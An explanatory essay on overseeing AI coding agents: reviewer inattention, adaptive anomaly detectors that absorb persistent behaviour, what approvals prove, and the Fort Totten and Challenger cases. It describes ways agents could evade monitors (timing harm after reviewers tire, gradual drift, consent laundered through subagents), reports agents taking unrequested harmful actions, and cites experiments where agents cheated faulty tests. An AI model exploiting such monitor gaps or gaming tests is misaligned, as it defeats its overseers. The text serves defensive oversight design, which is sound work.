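Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated overseer. The controls were weaker, though, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

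Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a larger task. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. The plan rejections show that the same population of users is willing to say no, but plans are longer, rarer and more varied than permission requests. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to steer the work, and a user may do it because the approach is wrong, without seeing any danger in the plan.

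We can infer very little from the 97% approval rate without knowing what share of actions were harmful. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier worked example, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only harmful actions would approve 99.99% of all actions. The real users rejected 3%, 300 times as many. The evidence of inattention comes from the planted commands, for which we know the right answer.

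Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and changing how a warning looks can't help users who have disabled it.

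### Whether ignoring repeats is a mistake

People who ignore repeated warnings may have sensibly concluded that the warnings are unreliable. In the worked example, only about 2% of warnings were correct. A reviewer who had examined a hundred of them and found two real problems would be right to think the next one was probably a false alarm.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been adjusting to this kind of experience through probability matching, which means responding to signals about as often as they have proved worth a response. If 30% of alarms are real, for example, people who match respond to about 30% of them. Ancker and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they didn't know what share of the reminders was useful.

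Matching is an understandable reaction to unreliable alarms, but it is a poor policy if one can't tell the alarms apart. Suppose a share p of warnings is real, examining one costs c, and examining a real one prevents harm worth H. If a reviewer examines a random share q of the warnings, the average benefit per warning is

q × (pH − c)

This increases steadily with q if pH is greater than c and decreases steadily if pH is smaller, so the best choice is to examine every warning or none. Matching does worse than the better of those two. With 83 real warnings among 4,083, a reviewer who matched would examine about 83 at random and find fewer than two real ones on average. If a 2% chance is high enough to justify a check, that reviewer misses almost all the harm, and if it isn't, none of the 83 checks was worth making.

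Responding to only some warnings makes sense when a quick look can show which ones are likely to be real. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, observed something like this in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. They filmed the rooms of ten infants for almost 2,400 hours, during which the equipment raised nearly 6,000 critical alarms. A nurse came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room.

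The nurses were selective about which alarms they answered. They were more likely to come for a slow heart rate than for low blood oxygen, and much less likely to come for a ventilator alarm. They responded more often when an alarm lasted longer, and more slowly to infants with chronic illnesses than to unstable ones. Most said they checked their handheld device and considered the infant's background before deciding whether to go. Half of the blood-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and a nurse who responded typically took about 55 seconds to arrive, so many alarms would have ended before anyone could get there.

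Joshi and colleagues also describe a kind of repeat that deserves more attention than the first alarm. In an earlier study of the same unit, they counted a repeat when a problem had lasted more than 45 seconds and no nurse had silenced or paused the alarm. Most brief problems would have ended by then, so the repeat was evidence of a more serious one, and nurses would have been wrong to treat the repeat as a mere copy. In the terms used earlier, r1 was greater than r0.

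The study shows that a low response rate can come from judgement as well as from inattention. It doesn't show that the nurses' choices were correct, since Joshi and colleagues didn't assess what would have happened if a nurse had gone to the other infants. To use judgement, a person has to take in enough of the warning to decide whether to respond. The nurses saw the type of alarm and knew the patient. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command whose text was plainly dangerous, so they either hadn't read it or didn't care what it said.

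Even that may have been reasonable for the testers, since reading 50 commands carefully might take several minutes and the study gave them little to lose from a mistake. Employees can be in a similar position if every check takes up their time but their company or its customers would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. A reviewer can therefore make a sensible choice that is bad for everyone who relies on the review.

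Distrusting a warning because of its record is also reliable only if future warnings resemble past ones. An agent might wait to do harm until its reviewer has stopped responding, whereas a newborn's heart trouble isn't timed to the nurses' inattention. If the agent can trigger many harmless warnings before a harmful one, the share that have been real so far doesn't predict whether the next one will be. A reviewer who stops looking altogether also can't discover that their estimate is wrong. Reviewers can therefore reasonably spend less time on a warning that has often proved false, but spending none is risky.

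### Measuring attention in a review queue

Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is better than counting alerts or overrides, because correctly ignoring a false alarm no longer counts as fatigue. They have not yet tested the measure, and it would miss people whose attention was already low when measurement began, which may have been true of both the clinicians and Anthropic's testers. A team should therefore look at the level of appropriate responses as well as the trend.

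Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing how often people override different kinds of alert. If people have stopped paying attention, their override rates should be similar for all kinds. In one study the researchers discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides in total. They think the clinicians may have underestimated the dangers these alerts warned about. If so, clearer wording would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

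A team using coding agents can plant requests that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving one has no effect. They should appear at random points in a session, so that reviewers who see them late are comparable with those who see them early. To detect a fall from 17% to 5% reliably, the team would need about 100 planted requests at each stage. Using several kinds of request would help separate the causes in the earlier table. If reviewers miss a dangerous command in the usual format but catch it in an unfamiliar one, they are probably habituated. If they miss it in both, a new design is unlikely to be enough.

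Planted requests also raise the share of warnings that deserve a refusal. Reviewers who know about them have more reason to read every request, so frequent tests could improve the attention they are meant to measure. If a team then stopped testing, the improvement might not last.

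## Detectors that learn to treat repetition as normal

Some overseers stop raising warnings about behaviour that persists, so a reviewer no longer even receives them. An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like and warns about departures from it. Many such detectors keep learning while they run, and if an unusual behaviour lasts long enough, they come to count it as normal.

### Why the baseline has to move

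A detector's baseline, its record of normal behaviour, has to change when legitimate behaviour changes. A coding agent that has spent a month fixing small bugs might start moving a company's data to a new system, and would then read more files and send more data every day than it ever had before. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that a detector fitted to the old conditions can then raise false alarms persistently, because it treats the new normal behaviour as anomalous. A detector that never updates will keep raising those alarms until somebody refits it.

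The simplest automatic correction is a moving average:

new baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × observation

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is 0.05, each new observation supplies 5% of the baseline, and everything older loses 5% of its influence.

Suppose an agent usually uploads about 100 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 10 megabytes. The detector warns when a day's uploads differ from the baseline by more than 3 standard deviations. One day the uploads jump to 200 megabytes, a rise of 10 standard deviations, and they stay there. If we ignore the daily variation, the gap that remains after n updates is

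gap = 10 × (1 − λ)^n standard deviations

With λ at 0.05, the gap is 9.5 after one update, 6.0 after ten, 3.07 after 23 and 2.92 after 24. The detector therefore warns on each of the first 24 days and stops on the 25th. The agent is still uploading 200 megabytes a day, but the baseline has risen to 171.

A larger jump doesn't prolong the warnings much, because each update closes the same fraction of the gap. A jump ten times as large would produce 69 warnings. Many detectors also learn the spread from recent data, which makes the warnings stop sooner. If this one updated its variance at the same rate as its average, the estimated standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 32 megabytes in two days, and the warnings would stop after the second one.

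The rule ignores why the uploads rose. A thief and a data migration both trigger 24 warnings followed by silence, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. An overseer that fed these results into a sequential test as if they were ordinary would mistake the silence for evidence against theft. With the scores used earlier, 24 warnings raise Page's cumulative sum to about 128, and 73 quiet observations bring it back to zero.

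A detector with a fixed baseline would register an excess of 100 megabytes every day, for a running total of 1,000 megabytes after ten days and 10,000 after a hundred. With the moving baseline, the daily excess shrinks as the baseline rises, and the total can never exceed 2,000 megabytes (the size of the jump divided by λ), even if the uploads continue for years. Adding up the daily excesses therefore works only if the baseline stays fixed. But if the uploads belong to a legitimate migration, a fixed baseline produces growing evidence of a problem that doesn't exist.

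### Habituation as an algorithm

Biologists use almost the same equation to describe animals that stop responding to a repeated stimulus. Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, credit John Staddon with the first mathematical models of habituation. The basic unit is a leaky integrator, a memory that each stimulus fills and that drains over time. In its simplest form:

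new memory = a × old memory + b × stimulus

response = stimulus − memory

*A formal analysis of the standard operating processes (SOP) and multiple time scales (MTS) theories of habituation* compares two leading theories that both attribute habituation to a shrinking difference between actual and remembered stimulation. If a = 1 − λ and b = λ, the remembered stimulation is the detector's baseline, and the response is the gap between the actual stimulation and that baseline.

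Natural stimuli usually come with pauses, during which the memory fades and the response recovers. *Minimal motifs for habituating systems* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2024) gives a version in which the response is the stimulus divided by 1 + memory². With the settings from one of the paper's examples, the peak response to the fifth pulse in a series is 29% of the peak response to the first. After a rest of ten pulse intervals, the peak response to the next pulse is 67% of the first.

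One integrator can't explain why animals also recover faster after closely spaced stimuli. *Multiple time scales in simple habituation* (Staddon and Higa, 1996) explained this pattern in a nematode worm with two integrators in series. The fast one absorbs most of a rapid series, so little reaches the slow one, and recovery depends mainly on the fast one. Eckert and colleagues also couldn't produce the effect with a single simple circuit, but two linked circuits reproduced all seven standard features of habituation that involve only one stimulus.

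These models show that a simple mechanism is enough to produce habituation. Whether habituation is wise depends on what the repetition implies. Smart and colleagues say its purpose is to save energy by ignoring benign stimuli. An animal that has survived a hundred taps has some evidence that taps are harmless, since a predator would probably have attacked by then. An overseer often has no such evidence, because an attacker can steal data without any visible consequence.

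Engineers have built detectors on these models. In *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro wanted an inspection robot that would learn a part of a building known to be free of defects, then travel through the rest and mark anything new. Their robot followed the wall of a ten-metre stretch of corridor and took readings with 16 sonar sensors. A network sorted the readings into 100 types. Each type had its own habituating connection to a novelty output, and the output for that type fell from 1 to a resting level of about 0.05 as the type became familiar.

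The filter did well in these small trials. After three learning runs, the highest novelty value in the first corridor was 0.12. The researchers then opened a door, and the value rose to 0.65 at the door and nowhere else. They also moved the trained robot to a similar corridor, where it registered about an eighth as much novelty as it did when trained in a large open space instead. Its strongest response there was to a doorway set deeper into the wall than those in the first corridor. However, it detected a thin crack in the first corridor on only some runs.

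Two more learning runs past the open door brought the peak back down to 0.05. This is harmless for a door, but a robot that kept learning would report a leaking pipe on the first passes and then stop reporting it while the leak continued. Marsland and colleagues avoided this in their measurements by alternating learning runs with runs in which they switched learning off.

*A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* describes a later design that can also forget. When the robot stops encountering a type of reading, that type recovers from full habituation in about 280 readings, or slightly less than three runs. As the robot learned to accept the open door, the closed door it had previously accepted became increasingly novel. Similarly, once the upload detector's baseline had settled near 200 megabytes, an agent that went back to its normal 100 would trigger 24 warnings.

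In *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, the same researchers used the filter to turn a robot towards whatever was newest. Habituation suits that purpose because the robot loses little by ignoring a wall it has already encountered. A habituating filter is a reasonable way to allocate attention, but its output doesn't measure how suspicious an input is.

### Control charts that absorb a fault

Quality-control engineers face this problem with self-starting control charts, which have no separate calibration period. A self-starting chart estimates the normal level from the same measurements it tests, adding each one to its average as it arrives. Such charts suit short production runs, which don't yield enough data to calibrate a chart beforehand. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, identifies "shift absorption" as a key limitation. If the process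 shifts and no alarm comes quickly, the faulty measurements enter the average, and the signal weakens although the fault remains.

Suppose a chart's average includes m good measurements from before a shift and j shifted ones from after it. The gap between that average and new shifted measurements is then only m/(m + j) of the true shift. If the chart started with ten good measurements, ten faulty ones are enough to halve the gap, and if it started with 100, it takes 100.

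The table gives the chance that each faulty measurement triggers an alarm after a shift of 3 standard deviations. These figures hold if the measurements are normally distributed, the spread is known, and the alarm limits are set at 3 standard deviations, which produces a false alarm about once in 370 measurements.

| Measurement after the shift | 10 good ones beforehand | 100 good ones beforehand | Fixed and exact reference |
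|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 2nd | 35% | 48% | 50% |
| 5th | 18% | 45% | 50% |
| 11th | 6% | 39% | 50% |
| 21st | 2% | 30% | 50% |

After ten good measurements, the chance of at least one alarm in the first five faulty ones is 83%. After 15 more faulty measurements, it has risen only to 93%. A chart with a fixed and exact reference would have a 97% chance of an alarm within the first five.

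Combining self-starting estimates with a cumulative sum helps with smaller shifts but doesn't solve the problem. In one of Bourazas's examples, ten good measurements precede a shift of 1 standard deviation. If we ignore random variation and treat the spread as known, a cumulative sum with the correct reference would reach his alarm threshold on the sixth faulty measurement, and the self-starting version would reach it on the eleventh. From about the thirtieth, the self-starting sum would begin to fall.

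Bourazas concludes that operators have a window of opportunity and should react quickly to the first signal. On a chart that absorbs shifts, repeat alarms become rarer while the fault continues, so a team that waits for a second alarm before acting may never get one.

The same thing happens in radio monitoring. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (Ardic and Koyuncu, 2026) simulates receivers that learn the normal background in order to detect unauthorised transmitters. One transmitter stayed on for 800 samples. A receiver that adapted to every signal it received stopped raising the alarm after about 150 samples, so it gave no warning for most of the transmission.

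### Drift, and training on what got through

Drift is a change in what normal data look like. A detector can handle it by keeping several baselines instead of a single moving one. AnDri, the detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), stores a number of normal patterns, tracks which are currently active, and compares new data with the most similar ones. During transitions it raised fewer false alarms than NormA, an older method that averages over all its patterns. Storing patterns separately also keeps a new one from overwriting the old. But if the detector adds any pattern that recurs, it can come to treat a persistent fault as normal.

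Drift can also occur without any single observation looking unusual. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested a statistic on data in which every point was ordinary but the mixture had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.79 and 1.0 on six datasets and 0.30 on a seventh. Similarly, a coding agent might routinely read files and upload data, but its uploads could rise from one action in 50 to one in five. A detector that judges actions individually would flag nothing, and an adaptive one would gradually learn to treat the new mixture as normal.

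Teams can produce the same absorption by retraining a detector on data that an earlier version has passed. In the worked example of a million actions, 100 are harmful and the overseer misses 17. If the team treats everything without a warning as normal, the new training set contains about 996,000 harmless actions and those 17. The misses matter despite their small number because they won't be a random sample of the harmful actions. Most will be of whatever kind the overseer recognises least well, and the next version will learn that this kind is normal, with few or no examples to the contrary.

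*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing every suspicious case from the data before training. Across eight detection models and ten security-related datasets, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, by an average of 11.2%. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is contaminated, which security teams rarely have. However, discarding every suspicious case will also remove some rare but legitimate behaviour, which the retrained detector may then flag more often. Any contamination that the cleaning method doesn't flag will also stay in the training data.

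Sharing baselines spreads contamination further. In Ardic and Koyuncu's simulation, receivers averaged their baselines with those of their neighbours. Without any defence, even the baseline of a receiver that never picked up the transmitter's signal shifted in proportion to the share of time the transmitter was on. An overseer that pools its baseline across many agents could similarly learn from one agent's misbehaviour to tolerate it in the others.

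All of this can happen by accident, and deliberate gradual change can exploit an adaptive baseline too.

### What the remedies cost

Whether periodic resets help depends on what the detector resets to. A detector that starts again from nothing learns its baseline from current behavior, so if the agent is uploading 200 megabytes a day, the detector will treat that as normal. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) also requires fresh warm-up data at every restart of a self-starting chart, so frequent resets mean frequent periods with little or no protection. Bourazas recommends restarting from the earlier good data once someone has investigated the alarm and corrected the fault. An automatic return to a saved baseline would at least bring the warnings back. With a reset every 30 days, the upload detector would warn on 24 days out of 30, whether or not the change was legitimate.

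A detector can also learn at two speeds. A second baseline with λ at 0.005 would keep warning about the uploads for 241 days, ten times as long as the first. People may do something similar, since *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans* found evidence that the brain tracks regularities over short and long periods at once. The two baselines are more useful together than either is alone, because a large difference between them shows that behaviour has changed recently and hasn't changed back. In the example, the difference peaks at 7 standard deviations after about 50 days, then fades. Slow learning delays absorption but doesn't prevent it, and after a legitimate change it causes eight months of false warnings.

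Gating keeps suspicious observations out of the baseline. In Ardic and Koyuncu's simulation, a gate that stopped baseline updates while the signal looked abnormal kept the alarm on for all 800 samples. The real background continued to drift during that time, and the receiver needed about 306 samples to recover after the transmitter stopped. A variant that kept moving the baseline at its last estimated rate of drift recovered in about 50, but it depends on that estimate being right. By the end of the intrusion, its baseline was somewhat too high, while the frozen baseline was much too low.

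An automatic gate also relies on the detector it is meant to protect. In other runs, with transmitters that were on only part of the time, a gate based on each receiver's own readings let 37% to 44% of the contaminated samples into the baseline. A gate also can't recognise a legitimate change, so it would hold the upload baseline at 100 megabytes forever. In effect, the baseline would still move with small changes but stay fixed when there was a large jump.

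Updating the baseline only on cases that a person has verified avoids relying on the detector's verdict, but the detector adapts more slowly. If people verify one observation in 100, the 24 updates in the example take about 2,400 observations, and after a legitimate change the detector will raise false warnings throughout that period. Waiting for the average to catch up makes little sense once a reviewer has confirmed that the migration is genuine. The reviewer can set the baseline to 200 megabytes at once and record who approved the change and why.

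*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* recommends a more automatic version, in which the system detects a change in conditions, suspends its decisions and retrains on data from the new conditions. This is sensible for machinery whose operators know they have changed a setting. For an agent whose motives are in doubt, it suspends monitoring just when behaviour has changed, then treats the new behaviour as acceptable while that is still in question.

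The remaining option is to keep a frozen baseline alongside the moving one. The moving baseline still catches sudden changes, and comparing it with the frozen one shows how far "normal" has shifted. In the upload example, the two are more than 3 standard deviations apart after seven days. The overseer could then send a single message that its baseline has moved from 100 to 130 megabytes a day, and keep that message open until somebody deals with it. The message would arrive 17 days before the daily warnings stop.

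A frozen reference has to be good from the start because it never improves. An average of ten observations is off by more than half a standard deviation about 11% of the time. When that happens, false alarms more than double for as long as the reference stays in use. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) cites a recommendation of nearly 300 observations for one kind of chart, or about 40 if the limits include a correction for the uncertainty. A detector that updates once a day would need most of a year to collect 300 observations. Somebody also has to check that the reference period was clean.

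The frozen reference seems the most worthwhile of these remedies for an overseer of AI agents, because it replaces a long run of warnings with a single decision about whether the change is legitimate. A reviewer has to make that decision after every real change in an agent's work, so a team whose agents change tasks every week would need a separate reference for each type of task. The protection is also lost if a reviewer accepts the new level without checking it, because the frozen reference then moves to 200 megabytes in one step, faster than the moving average would have.

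## What an earlier approval or dismissal proves

A reviewer who accepts a new baseline decides how the detector will treat every later upload at that level. Closing a warning often has the same effect. After someone approves the flagged action or dismisses the warning as a false alarm, the overseer may treat the next identical warning as harmless because the last one was. That inference is sound only if the earlier decision was good evidence and also applies to the new action.

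### What one approval is worth

An approval changes the odds of harm by the chance that a reviewer approves a harmful action, divided by the chance that the reviewer approves a harmless one. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of all requests, and since most requests are probably harmless, we can assume for this example that reviewers approve 97% of the harmless ones:

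0.864 / 0.97 = 0.89

One approval would therefore lower suspicion from 2% to 1.8%. If reviewers approved only 11% of harmful commands, the share the automated overseer let through in the same experiment, the factor would be 0.11 and suspicion would fall to 0.2%.

The two approval rates come from different groups of people, and real users may be more careful than the testers. But even if real users approved only half of the harmful commands, suspicion after an approval would still be about 1.1%.

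A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. Under the same assumptions, reviewers refuse 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises suspicion from 2% to about 9%. It would take about 13 independent approvals to cancel one refusal. If the log marks both outcomes as "reviewed", the overseer loses most of the information from the review.

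### Ten approvals in a row

Suppose an agent at 2% suspicion has had ten flagged actions approved. The effect of the approvals on that suspicion depends on how the reviewers reached them. The table leaves out any evidence from the warnings themselves.

| How the ten approvals came about | Factor on the odds of harm | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten careful and independent reviews | 0.00000000035 | About 1 in 140 billion |
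| Ten routine but independent reviews | 0.31 | 0.65% |
| Ten reviews by one person, who may approve everything | 0.88 | 1.8% |
| One routine review, copied to the other nine | 0.89 | 1.8% |

The first row uses the 11% approval rate for harmful actions and the second uses 86.4%. The third assumes that 15% of reviewers are careful and the rest approve everything, which also gives an average approval rate of about 86%. Ten approvals from one of these reviewers are no stronger evidence than one, because that reviewer would most likely have approved anything.

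An overseer that assumes the first row when another row is true will be almost certain that the agent is harmless. This is the opposite error to multiplying the likelihood ratios of copied warnings, and it is more dangerous because it makes the overseer ignore later warnings. The overseer can't tell which of the four rows applies from the word "approved" alone, so the log also needs to record who decided, whether each decision was separate, and how often that reviewer approves planted commands that should be refused.

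### Consent to something else

An approval can also authorise an action. If a user asks an agent to delete a particular branch, deleting it isn't overeager, however destructive the command looks. The overseer then has to work out how far the permission extends, because genuine permission for one action may not cover the next.

Claude Code's overseer often misjudges whether a user has consented to an action. When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the overseer had missed, it found that the overseer had usually identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but had accepted weak evidence of consent. In some cases the user had made a loosely related request, such as to "clean up" a proposed change, which doesn't mention overwriting anything. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the overseer's instructions,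 but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The fast first filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, while the full system missed 17%. Since the slower stage examines only what the filter has flagged, it must have released the other 10%, which is more than half of all the misses. It has time to reason about what the user wanted, so it can also wrongly infer consent. It is still worth keeping because it cuts false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%.

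Anthropic also tested an overseer that saw only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions of the versions tested, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An overseer therefore needs some evidence of consent. The deployed version reads the user's messages but not the agent's, so that the agent can't argue that the user has already agreed.

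Delegation can also make a task that no user requested look fully authorised, because a subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own idea. The overseer is instructed never to approve the most serious category of action, sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. The user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

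### Standing rules and single retries

Users can also approve actions in advance by writing standing rules, as 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had done by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

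A standing rule approves every matching command, harmful or not, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Even a thousand commands that ran under the rule are no evidence that the next one is safe. If the rule also keeps the overseer from checking the command, the lack of a warning is no evidence of safety either, just as when the overseer is offline.

Auto mode suspends the permission rules it detects as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete. The suspended rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

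Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a narrower kind of approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer model that examines requests to go beyond the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where it works. If the reviewer denies a request, the user can pick it from a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one retry. The approval applies only to that exact action in the same context. The reviewer still examines the retry and takes the approval into account, but it can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

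This avoids the error in Anthropic's missed cases, since approval of one action can't carry over to a similar one. But "exact" has to cover more than the command's text. If an agent gets approval to run a script and then edits the script, the same command does something different. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the script before the retry would catch the change. Codex's reviewer also sees messages that the agent has shown the user, so it may have to judge an agent's claim to have permission. Claude Code's overseer never reads such claims.

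Approving actions one at a time also creates more requests, and people who get many requests tend to stop reading them. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to permit routine work "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever". It suggests allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and avoiding rules for general tools such as Python. This approach seems right for work that is always safe. It doesn't help with an action such as uploading a file, which can be routine or harmful depending on the file and the destination.

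### Five days of alarms at Fort Totten

Deciding to disregard one kind of warning can also hide a different fault that triggers the same alarm. On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C., hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces how the alarms before the crash disappeared.

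Metrorail divided its track into about 3,000 electrical sections, called track circuits, which detected whether a train was present. Each week, the control centre's software raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that reported a train where there was none and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have missed one, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 circuits caused most of the alarms. Many came from circuits flickering between occupied and vacant with no train nearby. Because the flickering was common, the transit authority classed all these alarms as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

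On 17 June, after technicians replaced a part and raised the signal power, one circuit began missing almost every train that crossed it. For five days, its alarms cleared automatically. Faster trains passed through the section, but on 22 June a slow one stopped entirely inside it. The system treated the section as empty and instructed the train behind to accelerate to 55 miles per hour.

Classing the alarms as minor may have been reasonable for flickering circuits, but the decision also covered circuits that fail to detect real trains, which is a different and far more dangerous fault. The overseer in Claude Code makes a similar mistake when it extends consent from one action to another. The automatic acknowledgement was also worthless as evidence, because it came after 60 seconds whether or not a train was in danger.

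The NTSB inferred from the number of alarms that they would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, but this may not be the main reason that nobody acted. It was unclear how the controllers should respond to such an alarm, and their screens weren't meant for spotting an imminent collision. Even an attentive controller might not have been able to stop the second train. Engineers had a better opportunity in the preceding five days, when they could have found the fault. Every hour, the software saved track records that investigators later used to reconstruct what had happened. Comparing each circuit's alarms with its own history would probably have revealed the change within a day.

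The NTSB recommended checking these records continuously and alerting controllers when a train disappeared from them. The authority planned to reduce the false alarms first. Otherwise, controllers might have dismissed the new alerts as they had the old ones.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

At Fort Totten, a computer dismissed the alarms. By contrast, before the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost with its crew of seven in January 1986, engineers and managers repeatedly discussed the warnings and approved each flight.

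Pairs of O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The rings weren't supposed to erode, but hot gas damaged them on several flights. Engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and NASA kept flying on the grounds that the damage would stay within that limit. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that one ring from an April 1985 flight had lost 0.171 inches, although the calculated maximum was 0.090. The backup ring had eroded too. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight, but he waived it six times in a row.

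In December 1985, Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, asked NASA to close the problem. It gave 17 reasons, some of them plans for future tests. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, was still working on a repair. He told the Commission he had proposed closing the problem at that point "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request. But on 23 January 1986 somebody entered the problem as closed, apparently by mistake, and the review for Challenger's flight five days later didn't list it as an open constraint.

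Each safe return had seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. This was weak evidence, for much the same reason that a routine approval is. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, estimated 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record was almost certain if management was right and 79% likely if Feynman was, so it should have reduced the odds in favour of Feynman's figure by only about a fifth.

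The flight records contained better evidence. On the evening before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 0.3%. Estimating r1 and r0 from repeated warnings alone would be the same error, because it would leave out the warnings that weren't repeated.

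In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan calls what happened the "normalization of deviance", a term she popularised in a 1996 book on the launch decision. In her account, engineers and managers repeatedly redefined departures from expected performance as acceptable, without knowingly ignoring a danger. Each decision made sense to them at the time. After a flight with damage, the next often had less damage or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. When the damage became frequent, they took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

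Vaughan also explains why several levels of review didn't help. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their data and analysis, so they tended to confirm what the teams had already accepted. In the terms of the table above, their approvals were closer to copies than to independent reviews. She finds the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later. NASA had accepted for years that pieces of foam broke off and hit the shuttle.

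Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan's book mostly persuasive, but objected that her case for the managers' good faith relies too heavily on the fact that they followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He also noted that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, whose engineers recommended against the launch even though they lacked firm data. Those engineers may have been more worried beforehand than her account suggests.

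Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is much harsher. He argues that managers made an irresponsible choice against the advice of the engineers who knew the O-rings best, and that calling it a mistake hides who was responsible. He also denies that the rings had a safety margin. Following Feynman, he compares the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam, which shows that the design has failed even if the bridge is still standing.

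The Commission's evidence gives the critics some support, because the danger hadn't become normal to everyone. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in writing that the company could lose a flight and its crew. Another, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that Thiokol shouldn't ship any more motors until it had solved the problem. Vaughan explains well how the accepted limit could shift over several years, but her account is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when engineers objected openly and managers overruled them.

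Anyone designing an overseer should allow for both explanations. If reviewers have gradually accepted more risk, comparing each case with the original standard should help. If they close warnings because they want the work to proceed, someone with no stake in the schedule needs to decide which warnings are closed. In either case, even many closed warnings are weak evidence of how much danger there is.

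### When acceptance changes the agents

An approval affects what the overseer believes, but it can also change how agents behave if they see it. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at passing particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

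In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, where a computer labelled each program "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label was evidence of cheating, since a correct program couldn't pass the faulty test. But the agents seem to have taken it as permission, and some cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a single sentence explaining that programs were accepted if they passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

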